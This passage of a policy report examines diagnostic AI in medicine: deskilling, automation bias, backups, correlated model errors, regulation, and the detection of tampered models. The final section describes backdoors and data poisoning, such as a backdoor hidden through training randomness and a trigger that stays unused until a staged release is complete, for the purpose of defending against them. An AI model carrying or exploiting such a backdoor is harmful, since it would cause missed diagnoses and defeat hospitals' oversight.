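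AI tools for colonoscopy analyse the video during the examination and mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such tools raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

The study covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The tool was on some days and off others, according to a random schedule. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had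 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the data fit anything from a slight decline to a severe one. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before (about 6 per 100 examinations), and found slightly more cancers (eight, up from six). They may have been missing mainly the less dangerous growths, but these numbers are too small to be sure.

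Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the software's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. If this is the cause, the doctors still knew what an adenoma looks like but searched less thoroughly, a habit they could perhaps correct quickly.

### Objections to the Polish result

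Doctors were not assigned to work with or without AI, so other changes that winter could also have lowered the rate. One large change was the workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas.

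The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which would raise it. The decline in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was at least 60. They could not adjust fully for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

Five of the 19 doctors also account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. These five, all women, had started well above the others, and their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually high results tend to fall the next time by chance alone, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large declines at the centres with the highest initial rates.

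The results with the AI switched on are also puzzling, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, which is below their unaided rate before the AI arrived. Perhaps they had lost so much vigilance that the software only partly made up for it. Or perhaps the patients examined after the AI arrived had fewer adenomas to find, in which case the AI was helping as usual and the doctors had lost little or no skill. The study cannot show which explanation is right.

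### Later studies of colonoscopy

The best evidence against lasting deskilling is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

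The seven less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases.

This doesn't rule out a loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' detection rate runs from about 23%, a fall nearly as bad as the Polish result, to about 31%, which would be a rise. AI also didn't improve these doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

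The two studies also tested doctors in different circumstances. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If they are right, the Polish result is the better guide to a sudden outage, when doctors who are used to AI must immediately work without it, and the Norwegian result is more relevant when a supplier withdraws for months.

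Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline and the doctors with high rates improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors can improve through ordinary practice over three years, which could have hidden some deskilling in this study too.

In all this research, the doctor still steers the camera and watches the screen when the AI is on. If a hospital let an AI read scans alone, its doctors would get even less practice.

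### Doctors who never learn the skill

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they used AI, so their results are about losing a skill. The study did not test doctors who train with AI from the start and may never learn to work without it. A doctor who is out of practice can probably recover fairly quickly, but one who never learned would need the original training from someone who still has the skill.

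If new doctors never learned to diagnose without AI, the loss of skill would spread slowly through the profession. Assuming that careers last 35 years and the same number of doctors retire each year, doctors who trained with AI would make up 29% of the profession after ten years, 57% after twenty and all of it after thirty-five. An outage in the early years might cause little trouble because older doctors could take over, and a health ministry might wrongly conclude that its fallback was sound. Drills and time set aside to practise without AI could prevent the loss of skill, but they would have to begin while there were still doctors who could teach it.

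The evidence so far is limited and mixed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. A tool that marks growths may teach beginners what to look for, but the study included only six doctors.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists recommended what to do in 15 invented breast cases. They read a description of each case, without images, and an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. Junior trainees chose the right course 77.3% of the time with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. When the patient had cancer, this fell from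 92% to 48%. Senior trainees, who had all completed a dedicated period of breast radiology, did almost as well with a wrong estimate (89.3%) as with a correct one (90.7%).

Training therefore seems to help doctors resist wrong advice, although the seniors also had more general experience. The study does not show whether juniors who use AI throughout their training will become as resistant as today's seniors.

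### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a well-known 2023 experiment on automation bias in radiology. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

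Dratsch's experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, but *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a mammography pilot study from the same year, included them. Radiologists were right 61% of the time when they did not consult the AI. When they did, they were right 78% of the time if the AI was right and 28% if it was wrong. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice had a smaller effect, lowering professionals' accuracy in dermatology from 51.0% to 43.9%.

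Researchers have since tested language models in the same way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Half of the physicians received unchanged recommendations and averaged 84.9%. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases, and averaged 73.3%. If this second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, they scored only about 62% on the altered ones. The effect on those who read the errors was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

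| Experiment | Correct advice | No advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | – | 19.8% |
| Dratsch, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | – | 45.5% |
| 2023 mammography pilot | 78% | 61% | 28% |
| Junior trainees, breast cases | 77.3% | – | 45.3% |
| Senior trainees, breast cases | 90.7% | – | 89.3% |
| Dermatology | – | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Physicians with ChatGPT | 84.9% | – | about 62% (estimate) |

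Two experiments tested what happens when the AI overlooks disease, the more dangerous kind of error. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* found that radiologists reading chest X-rays missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported nothing abnormal. Sánchez describes a smaller study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain, whose median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

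Doctors don't automatically follow the AI, however. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and by the study's strict definition, its error caused harm in only 12. The way an AI presents its answer also affects how often doctors accept its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave American radiologists GPT-4's diagnoses in several formats. The radiologists accepted 25% to 31% of wrong diagnoses when shown a single answer or step-by-step reasoning, but 63% to 80% when the wrong diagnosis came first in a list of five.

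Citations can be just as misleading. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, and in only 8 of 23 where one did. These AI errors were accidental, whereas someone who controlled the model could choose both the wrong answer and the sources shown beside it.

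A warning may help doctors notice when an AI recommendation is wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were deliberately wrong. Those who also saw a traffic-light rating, based on the judgment of three other models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Such a rating would not help if the attacker controlled it too.

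Nearly all these experiments used wrong advice far more often than a careful attacker would. Doctors have good reason to become suspicious when half of an AI's answers are wrong, but they might not if only one in a thousand were. In other ways the experiments may exaggerate the danger, because no patient would suffer from a mistake and the doctors usually could not examine anyone, ask a colleague or wait to see whether the illness changed.

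### The level doctors fall back to

Even doctors who have lost no skill may be much less accurate than the AI they have to replace. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO system. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts and diagnoses patients step by step (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). Both MAI-DxO and the doctors in the study worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

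According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist doctors with reference materials managed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that doctors without reference materials correctly diagnosed 22% of them.

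If these results held in practice, an emergency department that lost the system would make 33 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients, even if its doctors had fully maintained their skills.

The real gap is probably smaller. Hospitals normally refer very hard cases to specialists or teams, which the study did not include. Medical journals publish cases because they are unusual, so success on these cases is a poor guide to ordinary practice. A doctor in a simulation also cannot notice that a patient looks worse than an hour ago. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could give a better estimate of the gap.

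Specialists can also be far less accurate without AI. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 Chinese orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions. Senior doctors' accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.3%, and mid-career doctors' from 42.2% to 68.8%. A little of the gain may have come from seeing the same cases twice.

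Doctors also need enough time to take over. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support increased the number of cancers found and cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. If a screening service reduced its staff to match and then lost the AI, each remaining reader would have nearly 80% more work. The service could delay screening for a few days, but not for months.

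### Surprising answers and corrupted ones

The more an AI outperforms doctors, the less useful their disagreement with it is as a warning. Suppose an AI and a doctor diagnose 1,000 very hard cases with the accuracy each had in Microsoft's study. For simplicity, assume that whether one is right doesn't affect whether the other is, and that when both are wrong, they give different diagnoses.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
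|---|---|---|
| AI right | 299 | 531 |
| AI wrong | 61 | 109 |

The doctor and the AI disagree in 701 cases. The AI is right in 531 of these and the doctor in 61, so a doctor who can't check the answer independently should usually trust the AI. If an attacker changes ten of the AI's answers, chosen at random, to wrong ones, the expected number of disagreements rises from 701 to 704. The doctor has no reason to treat those ten surprising answers differently from the hundreds that are surprising and correct.

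In practice, doctors often also misjudge the cases that an AI gets wrong, which would make cases that only the doctor gets right even rarer. On easy cases, where doctors need the AI least, they almost always agree with it, so they would notice a corrupted answer much more easily.

Hospitals have already used a poor model for some time without recognising how poor it was. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program from the records company Epic, meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. No attacker had tampered with it. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to work out how often it was wrong.

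## Backup systems and the duty to keep services running

When a diagnostic AI fails, the last resort is for doctors to work without it. A country can prepare stronger fallbacks, up to a second AI that takes over all the work. But a second AI helps much less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. If each system is down for 0.1% of the year and their failures are unrelated, they will both be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of their downtime has a shared cause, they will both be down for about 53 minutes a year.

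### Five fallbacks

The table lists the options roughly from strongest to weakest. The starting times are estimates for a hospital that has prepared.

| Fallback | Main cost | Time to start | What can disable it along with the main system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second full system | licences, computers and links to every hospital's records | minutes | a shared cloud company, underlying model or hospital network |
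| Smaller model inside the hospital | computers and engineers | minutes | crashed workstations, a lost scan archive, or a shared underlying model |
| Stored guidelines | clinicians' time to keep them current | at once | crashed workstations, unless there are paper copies |
| Remote human experts | doctors on call and a separate connection | minutes to hours | the network, or a rush of requests from every hospital |
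| Unaided local doctors | enough staff, and time to practise | at once, if one is on duty | a lost scan archive, or skills that faded while the AI did the work |

A second full system can be as accurate as the main one. To start within minutes, it needs working links to hospital records already in place before the emergency. Synnovis's engineers took months to rebuild such links.

A smaller model on the hospital's own computers keeps working when the cloud company fails or a foreign supplier withdraws, but it may make more mistakes. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 locally run models 200 written multiple-choice radiology questions. On average, the models answered 73.5% correctly, and 12.0% of their answers were errors that could seriously harm a patient. The largest of these models need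 more computing power than most hospitals own.

Stored guidelines can help both doctors and local models. When the models in that study could consult passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, their accuracy rose only to 76.0%, or 78.1% with a more elaborate search. With a short explanation written by a clinician, it rose to 94.1%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so no hospital could match that figure in practice. Still, the result suggests that finding the right passage matters more than storing a large library.

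Guidelines can't be used to interpret scans, so a remote specialist is the stronger fallback for images, but reaching one depends on the network. In July 2022 a faulty upgrade at Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, cut off more than 12 million users for over 24 hours. Solomon reports that the outage hit health care in remote places especially hard, because clinics there often consult specialists online. Rogers staff struggled to reach one another because the network they used for repairs ran on the equipment that had crashed. Michael Garron Hospital in Toronto later bought a second company's phone service and added it to selected staff members' phones as a modest backup.

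Remote cover for urgent cases need not take many doctors. The country in the worked example makes about 114 readings an hour. If one in fifty is urgent and takes a specialist ten minutes, the country needs about 23 minutes of specialist work an hour. A rota of about ten specialists could keep two on duty day and night, which would be more than enough. Covering every reading would take a rota of about a hundred.

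### How much a second system helps

A system that is down 0.1% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If two such systems fail independently, both are down one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), or about 32 seconds a year.

Shared causes change this result drastically. If each system is down for a share u of the year, and a share β of that downtime has a cause that disables both, then both are down for about

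βu + (1 − β)²u²

of the year. With u = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared causes alone account for almost 53 minutes, and chance overlaps add less than half a minute.

| Share of downtime with a shared cause | Both systems down, per year | Readings delayed, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32 seconds | 1 |
| 0.1% | 63 seconds | 2 |
| 1% | 5.8 minutes | 11 |
| 10% | 53 minutes | 101 |
| all | 8.8 hours | 1,000 |

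The joint downtime figures in the table apply only if the second system takes over instantly. If each failure of the main system lasts an hour, it fails about nine times a year. If each switch to the second system took ten minutes, doctors would be without AI for nearly 90 minutes a year, longer than the joint downtime in the 10% row.

The 32 seconds is also an average that no hospital would ever observe. If each outage lasted an hour, two independent systems would be down together about once in 57 years, for half an hour on average, and a health service could not wait long enough to check this. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA make the same objection to claims about software that must almost never fail. Experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates.

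Current AI services are down more than 0.1% of the time. In 2026, Anthropic reported 99.05% availability for Claude, and OpenAI reported 99.64% for ChatGPT. At those rates, both would be down at the same time for about 18 minutes a year, even if their failures were independent.

A backup also doesn't help with a hidden change until someone notices it, because the main system keeps producing results. *The AI Resilience Gap* therefore recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate an AI may become before they treat it as failed and switch to the backup.

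### Why separately built systems fail together

Buying a backup from a different builder does not guarantee independence, because different builders make the same mistakes. The classic evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which 27 students at two American universities were asked to write the same program without talking to one another. The program had to use radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

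The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. Six never failed, and 17 others succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The students had worked separately, but the same parts of the problem were hard for all of them.

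Supporters of backup programs disputed the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI systems as the programmers and found the same pattern. The 48 programs produced 429 shared failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

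They also found that imperfect backups are worth having. When they grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million inputs fell by two-thirds, from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently of one another, the average would have fallen below one.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A hospital wants both its main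 and backup systems to be accurate, so it may have to accept some overlap in their errors.

One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A hospital that bought one as a backup for the other would have had almost no protection against wrong answers, and it could not have known this from the brand names.

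The same tendency appears outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Suggested reasons include shared training text and similar methods of training on human feedback.

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real medical cases, most of them with X-rays of bones and joints. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, compared with about six expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. Doctors had chosen the cases because they expected AI to get them wrong, and the overlap across all verdicts was modest. Two systems had the same pass-or-fail result on a case 74.4% of the time,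 compared with 66.8% for independent systems.

Having several models vote may not solve the problem either. In tests by Wind and colleagues, groups of three models did no better than their best member, and all three chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of the questions.

Two models that make the same diagnostic mistakes, such as misreading the same hip image, can still protect a country well against an outage if they run in different data centres.

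Doctors may be the most independent check on an AI's answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that doctors make more errors when they are exhausted and overestimate the likelihood of diagnoses they have seen recently, while a language model's accuracy can change when someone reorders the same facts. But models trained on doctors' writing may learn doctors' habitual errors, so the paper recommends that hospitals test both on the same cases to see how often both get the same case wrong.

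### The cost of a second system

Sparrow and Hatherley wanted health services to use more than one AI, but raised several objections to their own proposal. They warned that there might be no comparable rival to buy. Connecting each AI to a hospital's computers and routines is a large part of its cost, and the money could help patients more directly. It would also be extremely hard to estimate how likely the main system was to fail, and so whether the backup was worth its price.

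A rival system can be a useful backup even if it is less accurate than the main one. With the invented error rates from the earlier comparison, the main system misreads 5% of cases, a rival 7% and doctors alone 15%. About 1,000 readings fall due during 8.8 hours of ordinary downtime a year, so using the rival instead of doctors alone would prevent about 80 misreadings, a small benefit for a second national system. If the main system disappeared for 19 days, as Fable 5 did, the rival would prevent about 4,200, so almost all of the benefit comes from rare, long outages.

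A ministry can work out how often such an outage must happen for the backup to pay for itself. If the second system costs $5 million a year and preventing a wrong reading is worth $10,000, it has to prevent 500 wrong readings a year. It would prevent 80 of them during ordinary downtime, and a 19-day outage would have to happen about once every ten years to account for the rest. Officials can judge whether the chance of such an outage in any given year is above one in ten more easily than they can estimate the exact probability.

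*The AI Resilience Gap* describes a way to reduce the cost of integration. Firms can connect their software to a common interface that works with several suppliers' models, and then replace one model with another. Hospitals would then build most of the links only once. However, the main and backup systems would both depend on the interface, and a fault in it could disable both.

Giving the second system a tenth of the daily work, rather than leaving it idle, would cause 2,000 extra wrong readings a year at the rates above. That is 25 times as many as it would prevent during ordinary downtime. A hospital could instead check whether the backup still works by running it on a sample of scans without showing doctors its answers, so that no patient would depend on the weaker system.

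The cheapest form of backup covers only urgent diagnoses. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that engineers would protect only the most critical functions. A health service could connect a second AI to the scanners that emergency departments use for suspected strokes, and let screening mammograms wait. This would work well for an outage of a few hours, but after 19 days about 51,000 less urgent readings would be waiting, including some for patients with cancer.

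### Drills and unaided practice

*When Healthcare Systems Go Dark*, by the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes how hospitals can rehearse for outages with live drills and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure. ECRI advises hospitals to rehearse realistic failures, such as long or partial outages, rather than idealised recoveries, and to revise their plans afterwards. It cites no evidence that hospitals that do this harm fewer patients during real outages.

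The best argument for drills is that a backup plan can look sound on paper after the people or skills it needs have gone. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls such a fallback "fictional". During the Rogers outage, staff at Michael Garron Hospital discovered that they had no backup for mobile phone service and couldn't reach some doctors. They could have found this out beforehand through an hour's drill with the phones switched off.

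A hospital could rehearse for an outage by hiding the diagnostic AI's answers from the doctors on a night shift and timing how long they took to read an urgent brain scan. A colleague who could still see the answers would step in if the doctors missed something dangerous. If a ministry chose the hospitals for these drills at random, it could later compare how they and other hospitals coped with real outages, which would provide some of the missing evidence on whether the drills help.

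Drills show whether a fallback works, but doctors also need to keep their skills between outages. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that unaided practice is enough. After the doctors began using AI, they still did almost half of their examinations without it, far more practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. If they really lost skill, this practice did not prevent it.

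Practice with feedback might work better than switching the AI off for 5% of readings, which would cause about 5,000 extra wrong readings a year at the invented rates. A doctor could read a scan, record an answer and only then see what the AI found. This takes more time, but the patient still benefits from the AI, and the hospital learns how accurate each doctor is without it.

### What the law requires

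The EU's main law on this subject is NIS2, a cybersecurity directive from 2022 that lists health care among its critical sectors. It requires medium-sized and large health-care providers to plan how to keep services running, including through backups and disaster recovery, and to consider the security of their suppliers. EU countries had until October 2024 to write these duties into national law, and many missed the deadline. The directive does not cover an AI supplier merely because hospitals depend on it, but it may cover one that also provides cloud services or makes medical devices.

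In Britain, the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 were still the main rules at the end of November 2026. They apply to health services, but a government speaker said in a parliamentary debate published by Westminster Brief that they had "fallen out of date". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend them. The minister who opened the main Commons debate on the bill in January began with the Synnovis attack of 3 June 2024 in south-east London, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

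The bill would add duties for data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and critical suppliers (MLex, 2026, *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework*). It could therefore cover companies like Synnovis, and perhaps the supplier of a national diagnostic AI. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later the bill was still going through Parliament (Business Quarter, 2026, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*). A Lords committee had warned that month that the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

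As of 2025, federal health privacy rules required American hospitals to back up patients' data and to have a plan for working through an emergency. Federal rules for hospitals that treated patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, also required two emergency exercises a year, which could be rehearsals for floods and fires. Neither set of rules required a fallback for a diagnostic AI.

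Financial regulators demand more. British banks must identify their important services, set a limit on how much disruption each can tolerate, and show that they could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible crisis. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025.

These regulators can also oversee critical outside suppliers directly, instead of leaving each bank to question its own. EU authorities named the first such suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system. *The AI Resilience Gap*, written in July 2026, reports that the Treasury was expected to designate major AI and cloud companies but had not yet done so.

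A health regulator with similar powers could make AI suppliers disclose which models and cloud companies they use. It could then calculate how much of the country's diagnosis depended on each one, which no single hospital can do. It could also set time limits based on how urgently patients need each test, perhaps 20 minutes for a stroke scan and two weeks for a screening mammogram. Hospitals would have to show that their fallbacks could start within those limits.

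Suppliers can also agree to help one another. After the Rogers outage, 13 Canadian telecommunications companies promised to carry each other's customers in an emergency. AI companies could make a similar agreement for urgent diagnoses if hospitals had already built links to the backup companies' systems. But neither an agreement like this nor a domestic regulator could keep a foreign model running if the supplier's government ordered the supplier to stop.

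## Preventing and detecting hidden changes to a diagnostic model

Suppliers and hospitals can make it much harder to secretly change a diagnostic model by recording where training data come from, requiring several people to approve each model, and digitally signing the finished file. But insiders who control those steps can still approve a corrupt model, so a country also needs ways to detect one. Errors that affect few patients take longer to detect than widespread ones. If a breast-screening AI began to miss every cancer in 1% of patients, a health service would need the results of about 1.2 million screenings to have a good chance of noticing.

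### From the training data to the hospital

The supplier can start by recording where its training data came from. For each batch of scans, it would note the hospital, the date and who labelled the images. It would also store a hash, a short code computed from the files. If anyone later alters the files, recomputing the hash gives a different code. If investigators find that one hospital's labels were false, the supplier can look up which versions of the model were trained on them and retrain those versions without them.

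Such a record of origin doesn't show that the labels were right. If an employee at a genuine hospital mislabels scans, the record is still accurate. Suppliers of general language models also have less control over their data, because much of it comes from public websites or commercial sellers, as RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

Several people should have to approve each version of the model before release. In the attack on Stryker, administrator access was enough to erase tens of thousands of computers. If a release needed separate approval from an engineer, a doctor and a health ministry official, an attacker would have to deceive or impersonate all three.

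The approvers cannot tell whether a model has been manipulated by reading its file of several billion numbers, but they can check that the recorded data and training program produced that file. For a small model that reads one kind of scan, a second team could repeat the training on its own computers and compare the two files. The files would match only if both teams used the same random numbers and removed small differences between their machines. If the second team chose the random numbers, this would also block the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid by tampering with those numbers. Repeating the training of a large general model would usually cost too much. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

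Once the approvers are satisfied, they sign the file, and the hospital's software refuses to load any model without valid signatures. This blocks a model altered in transit or on a hospital server, but not one altered before signing. In 2020 Russian state hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software. The company signed the update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Old versions also keep their valid signatures, so an attacker could reinstall one with a known fault unless the software checks the version number.

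A hospital can't check the model file if the model runs in the supplier's data centre. It receives only answers and has to trust that the approved model produced them. Some processors can issue a signed statement identifying the program they have loaded, and the hospital's software could request one regularly. Such statements are part of confidential computing, which also keeps data encrypted during processing. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as an important next step for protecting models, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

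Scanners can sign images in the same way. The standard file format has a feature for this, but hospitals have mostly ignored it. The AI would then reject a scan that someone had altered in the archive. An attacker who controls the scanner's workstation could still sign a false image. Ordinary compression or resizing also breaks a signature, so each program that legitimately changes the image would need its own key to sign the result.

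A staged release is poor at catching a subtle change, because the first stage includes so few patients with the disease. Suppose that the worked example's million readings are all screening mammograms, that 6 women in every 1,000 have cancer, and that the first stage covers 1% of the readings. That stage would include about one woman with cancer a week, far too few for a month's trial to show that a new version misses slightly more tumours. A backdoor would pass every stage if the attacker didn't use the trigger until the release was complete.

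If a version turns out to be corrupt, hospitals need an earlier one to return to. The supplier should keep several earlier versions in storage that its everyday administrators cannot alter, because an attacker who can replace the current model will probably try to replace the spare copies. Engineers can use the training records to choose a version that predates the suspect data. Someone also has to check periodically that the old model still works with hospitals' current scanners and software.

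### RAND's five security levels

These steps depend on how well the supplier keeps intruders out. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including stolen passwords, unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added protection |
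|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | weights kept only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | approval by several people; frequent comparison with a trusted reference copy; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | standard operations by leading state-backed groups | hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
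| 5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a fully isolated network for stored weights; eight layers |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mostly in how much a state wants the target. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. In those few, the attacker may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, have recruited someone on the staff, and have tampered with equipment before delivery. A national diagnostic AI might not normally be such a priority, but it could become one during a war.

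In 2024 RAND judged that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of its experts thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

RAND's levels cover theft, and its study explicitly excludes integrity. Limiting how fast data can leave is a good defence against a thief, who has to copy out a file that may be terabytes in size, but it would not slow down a saboteur, who only needs to get a small change in. Other protections work against both, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights and comparing systems with a trusted copy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to companies' technical know-how, but it also focuses on preventing secrets from getting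 out.

Level 5 also puts security far ahead of availability, which would suit a hospital badly. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. That is reasonable for a stored copy of the weights, but doctors waiting for a stroke scan to be read would want the fault fixed.

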